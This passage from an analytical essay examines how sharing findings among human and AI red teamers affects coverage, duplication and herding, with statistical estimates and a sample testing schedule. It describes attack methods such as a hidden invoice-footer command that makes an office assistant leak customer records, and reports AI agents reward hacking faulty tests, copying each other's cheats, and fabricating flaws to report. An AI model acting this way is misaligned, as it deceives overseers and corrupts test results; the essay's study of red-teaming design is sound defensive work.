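### What organisers tell testers before they start

An example attack in the instructions is in effect a finding shared with every tester before the exercise begins. In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found that some instructions include complete attack sequences while others give no examples.

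In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% of the time when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). The researchers suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a definition sets a boundary that may trigger a refusal.

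Imitation could raise the success rate while narrowing the search, as the experiments on fixation would suggest. The simulations measured only success, so they can't show whether this happened. In 1,000 attacks, 217 successes that mostly follow one example could expose fewer distinct failures than 144 successes of many kinds.

It is also uncertain whether the examples caused the difference in success. The researchers derived all 45 versions of the instructions from five real templates and did not add or remove examples, so the templates with examples may have differed in other ways that made attacks succeed. The attackers were language models, and people might respond differently.

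The researchers varied how precisely the instructions named a harm. For harms to people's autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest description to 15.3% with the most specific. For psychological harms, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% at the most specific. Organisers therefore can't assume that telling testers exactly what to look for will make them more successful, even in that area.

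Organisers may also share their plans with the people who defend the system. *Organization Matters* draws on interviews with 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming. It describes how defenders who review a list of risk categories in advance can strengthen the system against them. Red teamers then gain less from testing those categories, and their managers push them to invent something new. One interviewee recalled a manager telling his team to "use your imaginations" because engineers would already have blocked any strategy documented online.

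If the engineers really have fixed those problems, it makes sense for testers to move on. But known flaws often have undiscovered variants, as Google's figures suggested, and testers who avoid every known strategy are unlikely to find them. The interview evidence for this effect is thin because it rests largely on that one person's account.

Another interviewee said that red teamers who knew how colleagues had trained a model were less creative because they tended to look for bugs suggested by the training method. These red teamers had seen the defenders' work rather than each other's, but it still gave them a common starting point.

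In another case from the interviews, a tester used ChatGPT to rewrite a piece of false information in many ways, which gave him more material for attacking a model. He proposed the method to his team and everyone adopted it, after which, he said, the red team began to lead its exercises against the defenders. Sharing the method seems to have made the team more effective. It may also have made the team's attacks more alike, but he gave no count of distinct failures in the interview.

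Some teams avoid overlap by dividing the work. At one social media company, four people each monitored a different part of a list of keywords that the company's AI system was not supposed to use. When they met to coordinate, they discussed only those keywords. Another interviewee received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. A team could work through such a list without overlap and still miss every harm that doesn't involve a listed word.

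## What happens when the testers are AI agents

An organiser can give each AI agent its own part of a system to attack, much as human teams divide a list of keywords, or she can let the agents choose where to look and talk to each other. The effects of sharing information are easier to study with agents than with people, because she can run as many copies as she can afford and control everything each one reads. But copies of one model have the same training, so they may search in similar ways even if they never communicate.

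### A swarm and separate agents in 15 projects

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. The company used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects in two ways. In one, separate agents searched sections of core code Anthropic had assigned them. In the other, a *swarm* of 45 agents shared a forum. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same prompt, and could search anywhere in the projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were valid and new.

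| | Separate agents | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | Assigned sections of core code | Wherever they chose |
| Contact | None | Shared forum |
| Checks on findings | None described | Peer review, then an arbiter |
| Tokens (words or parts of words that the model produced) | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens per flaw | About 310,000 | About 100,000 |

The swarm found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the separate agents, using about four times as many tokens. However, roughly half of its flaws were outside the core code, where the separate agents had no instructions to look. Counting only flaws in the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Dividing all of the swarm's 27 million tokens by its 133 or so core flaws gives about 200,000 per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the separate agents, but this difference is uncertain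 because "roughly half" is imprecise and the separate agents found only 21 flaws. Much of the swarm's advantage therefore came from searching code that the separate agents were not assigned.

The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite its much larger budget. Capture-recapture gives a rough estimate of what else it missed. If the 21 flaws are typical of those in the core code, the swarm found about 57% of the flaws there, which implies a total of about 230. The two searches together found about 142 of them. Because the sample is only 21 flaws, the swarm's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 75%. The estimate of 230 is also more likely to be too low than too high, because both searches used the same model and the same flaws were probably easy for both to find.

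The comparison can't show what the forum contributed, because too much else differed. Agents that choose their own targets can go where flaws are easiest to find, with or without a forum. The swarm also found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so its longer run accounts for part of its higher total. And if Anthropic checked the two sets of findings differently, a flaw that counted in one might not have counted in the other. Isolating the forum's effect would require a third group of 45 agents with the same prompt, freedom, budget and review as the swarm, but no forum.

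Anthropic reports that agents in the swarm built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. It predicts that such coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search. A forum could well encourage specialisation, since an agent that sees others working on memory errors can turn to something else. But agents working alone for as long might also have built tools, and might have specialised by chance. The choice of model mattered, since a swarm of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, found only 41 flaws.

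### Copies of one model make the same choices

Anthropic's other experiments give an organiser reason to doubt that separate copies of a model search independently. In one, 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name its own branch, a working copy of the code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

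These agents could choose from an enormous number of names and titles and had no example to copy. If 30 agents converged in the same way when choosing where to start attacking a chatbot, 18 would begin in one place, and the group would have at most 13 starting points. Most additional copies would start in that same place. However, agents that favour the same name may not favour the same line of attack, and a tester that finds nothing in its first location can move on.

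Communication didn't always lead agents to choose different projects. Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to create something impressive. The agents could talk to each other, but more than half built either ray tracers, which simulate light to draw realistic images, or compilers that can compile themselves. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures. The agents hunting for flaws may have specialised more because their arbiter accepted only new findings, whereas the instructions Anthropic describes for the swarm experiment didn't discourage duplicate projects.

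Agents can also fail to use what one of them knows. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held further facts that made the other option better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

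This weakens the case for expecting a forum to combine partial discoveries. An agent that has found the first step of a two-step failure may not mention it, or the others may ignore it because they have settled on another theory. But the groups in this experiment had to agree on one answer. A tester on a red team can follow up a private lead without persuading anyone, so this problem should affect a red team less than it affected these groups.

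Anthropic expects agents in everyday use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different histories and come from different companies. An organiser could create some of that variety deliberately by changing the model, the software around it and what the agents have read, which were the only differences between agents in these experiments.

### How a cheat spreads from agent to agent

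Copies of an agent that make the same choices without contact might become even more alike once they see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how readily agents imitate each other in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems, each with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. Vaid instructed them not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer whenever it received that test's input.

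Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record showing which programs each member had submitted and whether the system had accepted them. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat also raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 terra.

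Marking the cheat as rejected reduced imitation but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. This suggests that labelling an entry in a red team's log "duplicate" or "already fixed" may not stop other agents from copying it.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and supplies a method that works. Permission matters less in red teaming, where testers have instructions to attack. But a shared list of successful attacks does supply methods, and agents rewarded for success would have the same reason to use them. Removing identical texts would not catch the copied attacks, because in Vaid's first experiment every agent that cheated wrote its own code.

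The experiments show strong imitation, but they don't measure narrowing. Cheating was the only way to get a program accepted, whereas a red team usually has many ways to succeed. Vaid counted how many agents cheated, not how many approaches they tried. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. It may have done so out of respect for the rule, so we can't infer whether it would also avoid copying a colleague's attack, which breaks no rule.

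Limiting contact between agents slowed the spread of cheating but did not stop it. Vaid built networks of 256 agents and planted one agent that always cheated. Each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating spread less in clustered networks (26%) than in random ones (34%), but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

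An organiser can make agents forget what they have seen, which she can't do with people. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on their next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. Starting a new conversation therefore seems to remove most of the earlier cheat's influence on agents, whereas a break only sometimes has this effect on people.

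Imitation could also fill a shared record with false findings. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes AI agents that Cloudflare, an internet company, uses to find flaws in its own code. Some edited a program so that their attack would work, then reported the flaw they had created. If an arbiter accepted one such report and other agents copied the method, the swarm's total findings would rise without any gain in coverage. Cloudflare guards against this by requiring each attack to work on the original code.

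### Whether different models find different flaws

If copies of one model search in similar ways, an organiser might do better with several different models. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at roughly equal effort. The researchers took 95 known flaws in eight open-source projects and told ten inexpensive models which files to examine, but not what was wrong in those files. Each model worked separately and made four attempts to find each flaw.

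The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 flaws in four passes. One pass from each of the four best models together found 68 on average, only three more. But the other three models were weaker, finding 62, 58 and 56 flaws in four passes each, so the mixed group found about eight more flaws than its members averaged separately. Mixing three inexpensive models also saved money, since their twelve passes found 70 flaws for $66, while GPT-5.6 luna's four passes cost $128.

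These gains are modest, and Simecek and colleagues describe the comparison of mixed groups as exploratory. They work for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws and whose own system discovered all 95 flaws. Still, they found that repeated passes by one model were more alike than independent passes would be. That is a good reason to switch models instead of rerunning the same one.

Different models still overlook many of the same flaws. In *HoF-Bench*, all ten models missed 11 of the 95 flaws in 40 passes, and nine of those 11 were in C code. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, found the same problem with more capable models. They gave eight of them 265 real code changes that had each introduced a security flaw. The four best models found between 74% and 78% of the flaws.

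By the independence formula, those four would together miss about one flaw in 265. They missed 24, and adding the other four models found only one of those. Differences in how hard the flaws are to find could explain much of this, as with human testers. An organiser who assumed that eight models search independently would still badly overestimate their coverage.

In 68% of misses, the model reported something in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. This is partly a result of the test, because the code change had pointed the model to that file. But spreading agents across more files would not by itself have found those flaws, because finding them required a different way of examining the same code.

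Other comparisons suggest that weaker models add little to what the strongest ones find. In *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working attacks, two leading models succeeded on partly different targets. The other models together succeeded on 61 targets, including only four that both leading models missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of AI systems that build and test software, cites research by Goel and colleagues in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. If that trend continues, mixing the best models may widen a search less than it does now.

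Single runs are also unreliable, which makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) examines 24 configurations that each searched the same code twice. Depending on the model, between 35% and 83% of the flaws found in either run appeared in both. In the pooled results, 14% of the security flaws were found by only one model, but the other models might have found some of those with more runs. To show that a second model adds something, a researcher has to compare a run of that model with another run of the first.

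### Giving the same model another starting point

Changing a model's testing method can increase the number of bugs found more than changing the model. *PBT-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents find 365 bugs, counting a bug as covered if an agent finds it in at least two of three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, covering 317 bugs with *property-based testing*, in which the tester writes a rule that a program should always obey and then generates many inputs to try to break it.

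The set of runs that added most to those 317 bugs came from the same model in the benchmark's baseline mode, which found 30 more. All the other combinations of model and method together added another 16. The two methods evidently led the model to test different things, even though its training was the same.

In a similar case, Yang and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 inside a *harness* that Anthropic had designed for security reviews. A harness is software that supplies a model's tools and directs its work. With it, the model found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed in ordinary use. This setup cost about ten times as much, and each successful report contained more than a dozen findings, so extra effort may account for some of the gain. But a harness from OpenAI lowered the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found by about eight percentage points, mainly because the model more often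 reported nothing.

Cloudflare combines several starting points with a record of what its agents have covered. It divides each codebase into cells, one for each combination of code area and attack type. After the first round, an agent looks for cells that the others have barely tested and creates new tasks there. An agent that notices something outside its own task can start another agent to pursue it instead of leaving that task. Cloudflare had earlier found that one run of its original, simpler system caught only about half the bugs that several runs would.

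Dividing the work did not eliminate overlap. Cloudflare pooled 13,841 findings from this system and another one and identified 5,442 (39%) as duplicates, some because staff had already recorded the same problem elsewhere. The company hasn't compared its method with one that lets agents choose where to search, so the duplicates can't show whether cells improve coverage. But directing agents to neglected cells at least counteracts the tendency of identical agents to start in the same place.

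### How training narrows an attacker

Agents can become more alike before an exercise begins if their developer trains them to attack. Suppose an attacker uses three kinds of attack equally often, which succeed 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share of attacks by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. After five rounds, the attacker uses the best kind 88% of the time and the worst less than 1% of the time. Its success rate has risen only from 20% to 29%, and it now tests much less often for failures that the other two kinds expose.

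Tava observed this kind of narrowing in the attacker that kept about 62% of its original variety. In each of 24 training updates, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. Training made successful attacks more likely and unsuccessful ones less likely, compared with the average for that request. The attacker received no extra reward for succeeding in a new way.

Attacks that presented the harmful request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Those that asked for the answer in another form, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% to 16%. Some of the three runs ended up more concentrated than others. In one, the hypothetical approach made up 79% of successes at the end, while in another, successes were still spread across four main approaches.

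Stopping early would have preserved more variety, but the attackers would have succeeded much less often. In two of the three runs, variety first rose well above its starting level. After eight updates, the attackers retained between 79% and 108% of their starting variety, but their first attempts succeeded on only 4% to 42% of requests, compared with 58% to 85% after 24 updates.

Some of the measured loss of variety may come from the attacks getting longer. In two runs they roughly doubled in length during training, and Tava's method tends to rate longer texts as more alike. Among attacks of similar length, 68% to 72% of the variety remained. Tava also didn't train any attackers with a different reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the narrowing came from rewarding success alone. An earlier paper, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), reported a similar collapse in variety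 when an attacker and a defender trained together.

Training an attacker against several defenders may broaden the range of attacks it finds. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to plant hidden commands in what other AI agents read. In early trials with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The researchers therefore trained against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would beat them all. Attacks that worked against one of nine defenders often failed against the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender's weaknesses.

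Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of the finished attacker's attacks by reading them, and they give no count of distinct failures. The attacker succeeded in far more of the scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena than the human participants had. But the researchers caution that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not consider.

The same work shows why organisers shouldn't try to prevent narrowing by hiding all results from their agents. In another experiment, an attacker either made its attempts independently or saw how the defender responded to each one before making the next. With the same number of attempts, it broke more scenarios when it could see the responses. An agent can evidently learn from its own failures, even if seeing other agents' successes might draw it towards the same attack.

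### Rewards for doing something different

A developer can also reward an attacker directly for variety. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an early version of this approach by Alex Beutel and colleagues. Automated attackers at the time tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. Beutel's team first had a language model list many different goals, such as getting advice on stealing a car. They then trained an attacker to achieve those goals, rewarding it both for success and for how much each attack differed from its earlier attempts.

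In the example of three kinds of attack, a simple version of this rule would divide the reward for each success by how often the attacker uses that kind. The attacker would then have no reason to abandon any of them, and would settle on using them 50%, 33% and 17% of the time, with an overall success rate of 23%. Without the rule, it would eventually use only the most successful kind and succeed 30% of the time. With the rule, the developer gets almost a quarter fewer successes but keeps testing for all three kinds of failure.

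The effect of rewarding AI attackers for different attacks depends on how the developer measures difference. An attacker rewarded for attacks that look different may learn only to change its wording, as human testers might if they received a bounty for reworded versions of a known attack.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, show how the trade-off can look in practice. They started with about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics for disguising them, all collected from the internet. They gave an attacker model one request and one tactic at a time to turn into an attack. An earlier method, WildTeaming, chose these pairs at random, but Zymet and colleagues trained a small program to predict which pairs would succeed.

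Before each attack, the program considers 500 random pairs. For each, it estimates the chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is, then draws a random score from the range of plausible values. It uses the pair with the highest score for the next attack. An unfamiliar pair has a wide range, so it sometimes scores high enough to be tried. One setting controls how wide the ranges are, and narrowing them shifts the program from exploring towards choosing pairs like those that have already worked. Once a pair succeeds, the program can't choose it again.

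The researchers made 10,000 attempts with each method on each of three models. These results are for Llama-3-70B, and the other two models showed the same pattern.

| | Random pairs | Learning, with more exploring | Learning, with less exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 9% | 16% | 45% |
| Successful attacks | 876 | 1,552 | 4,500 |
| Different requests among them | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
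| Different tactics among them | 876 | 1,414 | 2,933 |
| Average similarity of successful attacks (higher means more alike) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The version that explored less had by far the most successes, but it used each successful request about four times on average. The version that explored more succeeded about a third as often but got answers to more of the harmful requests. An organiser who wanted to know how many kinds of request the model would answer would therefore choose the wrong version if she looked only at success rates.

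But even the version that explored less got answers to more distinct requests than random choice did, although its attacks were more alike. So more similar attacks don't necessarily cover less. If an attacker succeeds five times as often, it can concentrate its search and still find more. The same could be true of Tava's attackers, which lost over a third of their variety but rarely succeeded before training. Finding out would require counting the distinct failures they exposed at each stage.

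Counting requests and tactics doesn't settle that either. Zymet and colleagues took the successes of the version that explored more and grouped them by meaning. The 1,321 requests fell into 14 topics, and the 1,414 tactics fell into nine families, such as role play and fictional settings. If each family exploits one weakness, the 1,414 tactics may have exposed only nine distinct failures.

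## Choosing what testers may see, and testing the choice

An organiser of human or AI testers can choose who sees each finding, when, and in how much detail. She can also assign testers to areas or let them choose their own, and decide whether to pay for duplicate findings. One choice can undo another. For example, if she pays for duplicates, testers will copy findings from a shared list that was meant to spread them out.

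### How much of a finding to show

Suppose a tester hides a command in the footer of an invoice, and an office assistant that reads the invoice emails customers' records to a stranger. The organiser could tell the tester's colleagues about this at four levels of detail:

- the area: somebody has spent six hours on documents that the assistant reads
- the type of failure: the assistant disclosed private data
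- the method: a command in a footer, worded like a note from the accounts department, got past the filter
- the full attack: the invoice itself

Testers who see only which areas their colleagues are searching have nothing to copy, but they can avoid searching the same areas. A map of these areas should show the hours spent in each and leave out the successes, because knowing about a success can keep people from searching elsewhere, as knowing about a ruby did in Hoelzemann and colleagues' game.

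When testers share the type of failure they found, such as a leak, colleagues learn what is possible, but one who was working on medical advice may drop it to look for more leaks. Colleagues who see the method can build on the discovery. With the full attack, they can also change one part at a time to learn why it works, or reword it and claim a new finding.

Anthropic has argued for comparing notes on tests that put models in difficult simulated situations. According to VentureBeat, it reasoned that no single team can explore every useful idea for such a test. Such notes are closer to methods than to finished attacks.

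The table's middle three columns are inferences about a red team, and the last column gives the nearest measurement. None of those measurements counted distinct failures in an AI system.

| What testers see | Duplicate reports | Coverage | Estimate of what remains | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Most | Best for unrelated failures | Usable, but usually too low | Groups without contact tried the most different routes between cities |
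| Areas and hours | Fewer | Probably higher | Too high, because testers avoid each other's areas | None |
| Types of failure | Uncertain | Higher for the types named, lower for others | Too low if testers converge | Students who saw ideas on common subjects covered fewer categories |
| Methods | Fewer if repeats earn nothing | More variants, fewer unrelated failures | Wrong in either direction | Totem builders scored more than twice as much when they saw recipes |
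| Full attacks | Fewer if repeats earn nothing | As for methods, with more copying | Wrong in either direction | Programmers who saw each other's code tried 30% fewer approaches |
| Failed attempts | Little change | Higher if the notes are detailed | Too low if everyone abandons the same area | Learning where a topaz lay had no significant effect on exploration |

Limiting who sees an entry, or delaying its release, should soften these effects and leave the organiser some independent lists. But if testers share only within small teams, different teams will file more duplicates, and one team may miss a variant because another team has the clue needed to find it. The experiments on partly connected groups and intermittent contact measured scores and the variety of answers, so the effect on coverage is again an inference.

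### Giving each tester an area

Assigning each tester an area spreads testers out without showing them one another's findings. Google DeepMind's STAR method (2024) generated instructions for human red teamers by filling in a template with details such as the rule they should try to make the model break. Its developers reported that this improved coverage, but a template covers only the risks that someone thought to include.

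Developers often make that choice before outside testers arrive. In 2024, OpenAI described a process in which its staff set the first priorities based on what they knew of a model's abilities, and external red teamers later refined or expanded them. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI also listed the kinds of flaws it was interested in for a public red-teaming challenge, including hidden motivations and misuse of tools.

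CSET compares choosing what testers may see to a bank hiring people to break into its vault. A bank that fears burglars gives them lockpicks and rope, while one that fears a con artist gives them personnel files. Lockpicks would look suspicious to the employees a con artist has to fool, so equipping the team for one attack can spoil the other. CSET found a similar problem when it surveyed 23 red-teaming tools. A tool with a fixed set of prompts can't be used for a new kind of attack until a developer adds it, and many of the tools no longer have an active developer. An organiser who gives 24 testers 24 areas and one such tool may get much less variety than she planned.

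Assigning areas to testers should nearly eliminate duplicates between areas and even out coverage of the listed areas. The main drawback is that testers may miss failures outside their areas, which has some measured support. About half of the flaws Anthropic's swarm found were in code that the separate agents weren't assigned.

If no two testers share an area, the organiser also can't use overlap between their findings to estimate how many failures remain unfound. She could assign each area to two testers who don't know about each other. With 24 testers, she would then have 12 areas instead of 24. She could also give everyone one day in five to follow ideas that fit no area.

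### Paying for duplicates

Mozilla announced in 2020 that it would split the bounty for a Firefox flaw among everyone who reported it within 72 hours of the first report. Until then it had paid only the first person to report a flaw, as bug bounties usually do.

Both rules make common failures worth less than rare ones. Suppose four testers search independently, and one of them has found a failure that each of the others has a chance p of finding. If the organiser splits the reward equally, the average share that the finder receives is

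[1 − (1 − p)⁴] / 4p

A finder's average share is 41% of the full reward for an easy failure (p = 0.60) and 93% for a hard one (p = 0.05). Paying only the first reporter gives the same averages if each finder is equally likely to be first. But splitting the reward removes the extra pay for reporting an hour sooner, so a tester can take the time to check her work and describe the cause.

Paying every finder in full makes an easy failure worth as much to a tester as a hard one. It also rewards bug hunters who pass a flaw to friends before reporting it, a practice CERT/CC has encountered. Splitting one payment among the finders removes that incentive, because the total stays the same however many people report.

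Full payment does have one advantage when testers work apart, because it gives them no reason to withhold a finding they suspect others have made. In the earlier capture-recapture example, two testers found 30 and 40 of a system's 100 failures, with 12 in common. If the second tester withholds six of the shared failures because she expects no money for them, she reports 34, and the estimate of total failures rises from 100 to 170 (30 × 34 / 6).

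| Payment rule | Duplicate reports | Coverage | Estimate of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reporter only | Some testers withhold them | Favours rare failures but also haste | Too high if testers withhold |
| Split among finders | More than above | Favours rare failures, with less haste | Less distorted |
| Every finder in full | Most | Favours easy failures | Best, if testers don't collude |
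| Nothing for entries on a shared list | Fewest | Discourages copying | Too high if testers avoid the list |

These effects are also inferences. The closest measurement comes from Hoelzemann and colleagues' game, in the rounds that paid only the first player to reach a mountain. An organiser could sensibly pay everyone who finds a failure while testers work apart, then stop paying for listed failures once testers can see the list. In both periods, she has to merge findings that share a cause before she pays.

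### What OpenAI's outside assessors can see

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four outside organisations whose staff would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Their work includes both red teaming and reviewing evidence that OpenAI has already collected. OpenAI faced the same choice about how to divide work among them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had said in September that it expected assessors to take different parts of its safety cases according to their expertise. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is managing the risks of an activity adequately.

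Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scopes of three of the agreements, and Transluce has published its own.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and later the systems that monitor models |
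| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |

Apollo Research and METR have different assignments but could find the same failure. Apollo Research will ask whether training rewarded models for subverting their safeguards, while METR searches a training run for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed.

Assessors in OpenAI's embedded assessment pilot probably won't see each other's results before publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's access, payment, redactions and ways of appealing a decision, but includes no arrangement for exchanging results with other assessors. The older contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) treat the assessor's own results as confidential information, and the assessor promises "not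 to disclose it to others", though OpenAI could approve a publication in writing. The 2026 agreements may have different terms.

OpenAI receives Transluce's report in advance, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version. If the committee received every assessor's full report, it could merge the findings by cause and see which ones two assessors had found separately. Any estimate of how many failures remain unfound would probably be too high, though, because the assessors have different tasks.

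The assessors may not see each other's work, but they do see OpenAI's, which could steer them all in the same direction. Transluce will review tests that OpenAI selects. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches, Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". METR has more freedom because it can set its own priorities within the training run.

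Rules about sharing cannot make up for missing access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months on four questions, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite answer.

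OpenAI has also shared work to avoid duplication. Before it released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it retrained them to see how dangerous an attacker could make them. It then asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of having them repeat the expensive experiment. Their comments changed the final procedure. This was probably a good choice, because few outsiders could have run the experiment. But the reviewers started from OpenAI's approach, so they were less likely to find failures that a different approach would expose.

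METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a third arrangement. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked the companies what it could disclose, and then published a joint report. This meant one assessor could look for the same problem at several companies, while each company initially saw only its own report.

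### Who should hold a working attack

An attack shared to help other testers can also help criminals. In the same 2024 account of its red teaming, OpenAI warned that exposing a little-known jailbreak could speed up misuse, and called for strict control over who has access. In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues note that some researchers publish their prompts in full while others withhold them to prevent misuse.

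The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. If each reader independently has a 1% chance of leaking an attack, carelessly or on purpose, the chance of a leak is 6% with six readers and 21% with 24. Sharing attacks only within teams therefore limits misuse as well as copying. If the testers are AI agents, an organiser can also cut off their internet access and delete what they have read.

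Demonstrating an attack with a harmless request offers limited protection, because a prompt that gets a chatbot to explain lock-picking may also get it to explain how to make a poison, and any competent reader will try the substitution. For the most dangerous harms, an organiser could give the full attack to the developer and one or two specialists, and tell the other testers only which area it concerns, though those testers would then probably find fewer variants.

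Software developers already release information about flaws in stages. When OpenAI finds a flaw in someone else's software, its policy is to tell the vendor, though it may also inform a limited group of security agencies without the vendor's consent. It may tell the public if the vendor agrees or there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw. A red-team organiser could likewise wait to show testers an attack until the developer has fixed the failure. The fix lowers the risk, and testers can still look for variants it missed. But it also changes the system during the exercise, so findings from before and after the fix come from different sets of failures.

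### A schedule for 24 testers

Suppose an organiser has 24 testers and ten days to attack an office assistant. She randomly divides the testers into four groups of six and lets nobody change the assistant until the exercise ends.

| Days | Group A | Group B | Groups C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Apart | Apart | Apart |
| 5–7 | Apart | Map of areas | Map of areas |
| 8–10 | Apart | Map of areas | Full findings, within each group |

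For the first four days, the testers have no contact with one another, and each earns the same amount for every distinct failure she finds, even if others have found it too. On the fourth evening, the organiser saves all 24 lists. Suppose they contain 60 distinct failures, of which 24 appear on only one list. The simplest jackknife adds 23/24 of those 24, or 23, for an estimated total of 83. This gives the organiser a rough minimum for the total number of failures before the testers can influence one another's findings.

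On day 5, groups B, C and D receive a map. Its rows are the things the assistant can read or do, such as documents, email and the calendar, and its columns are broad kinds of attack. Each cell shows only the hours that testers in the three groups have spent there. A tester who sees 50 hours in the cell for hidden commands in email and none in the cell for calendar invitations can decide for herself where to test next.

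From day 8, members of groups C and D see their own group's findings in full, including explanations and failed attempts, but not the other group's list. For attacks that could help someone cause mass harm, the organiser shows them only the area. She also stops paying them for anything already on their own group's list. Group B keeps using the map, in case full sharing in the last three days turns out to be a mistake.

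Over the whole exercise, testers spend 55% of their time apart, 30% with the map and 15% with full findings. Nobody knows the best way to divide this time. Four days at the start is a guess, and a simpler system might need only one.

Group A serves as the check because its six testers never see anyone else's work. At the end, the organiser can compare their list with the combined list of the other 18. Suppose group A has found 40 distinct failures, the others have found 70, and 32 are on both lists. The estimated total is 70 × 40 / 32, or about 88. Together they have found 78, so at least ten or so seem to remain. If only 20 were on both lists, the estimate would be 140, with 90 found and 50 remaining. The other 18 would also have missed half of the failures group A found, which is a strong reason to continue testing.

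She can check the log for herding sooner than that. If the busiest cell gets 20% of group C's attempts before day 8 and 60% afterwards, while group A's attempts stay spread out, the shared list is probably causing the herding. She could then close the list for a day and send each tester to a cell that the group has neglected.

This schedule protects against a bad choice but can't show which policy is best. If group C finds five more failures than group A, the difference may be due to one unusually good tester.

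### A trial to compare the policies

A proper trial would repeat the comparison with many groups of six, randomly assigning each group to one of three policies: members never see each other's findings, see all of them after working apart for half the exercise, or see all of them from the start. In the groups without sharing, members would work alone and the researchers would pool their results.

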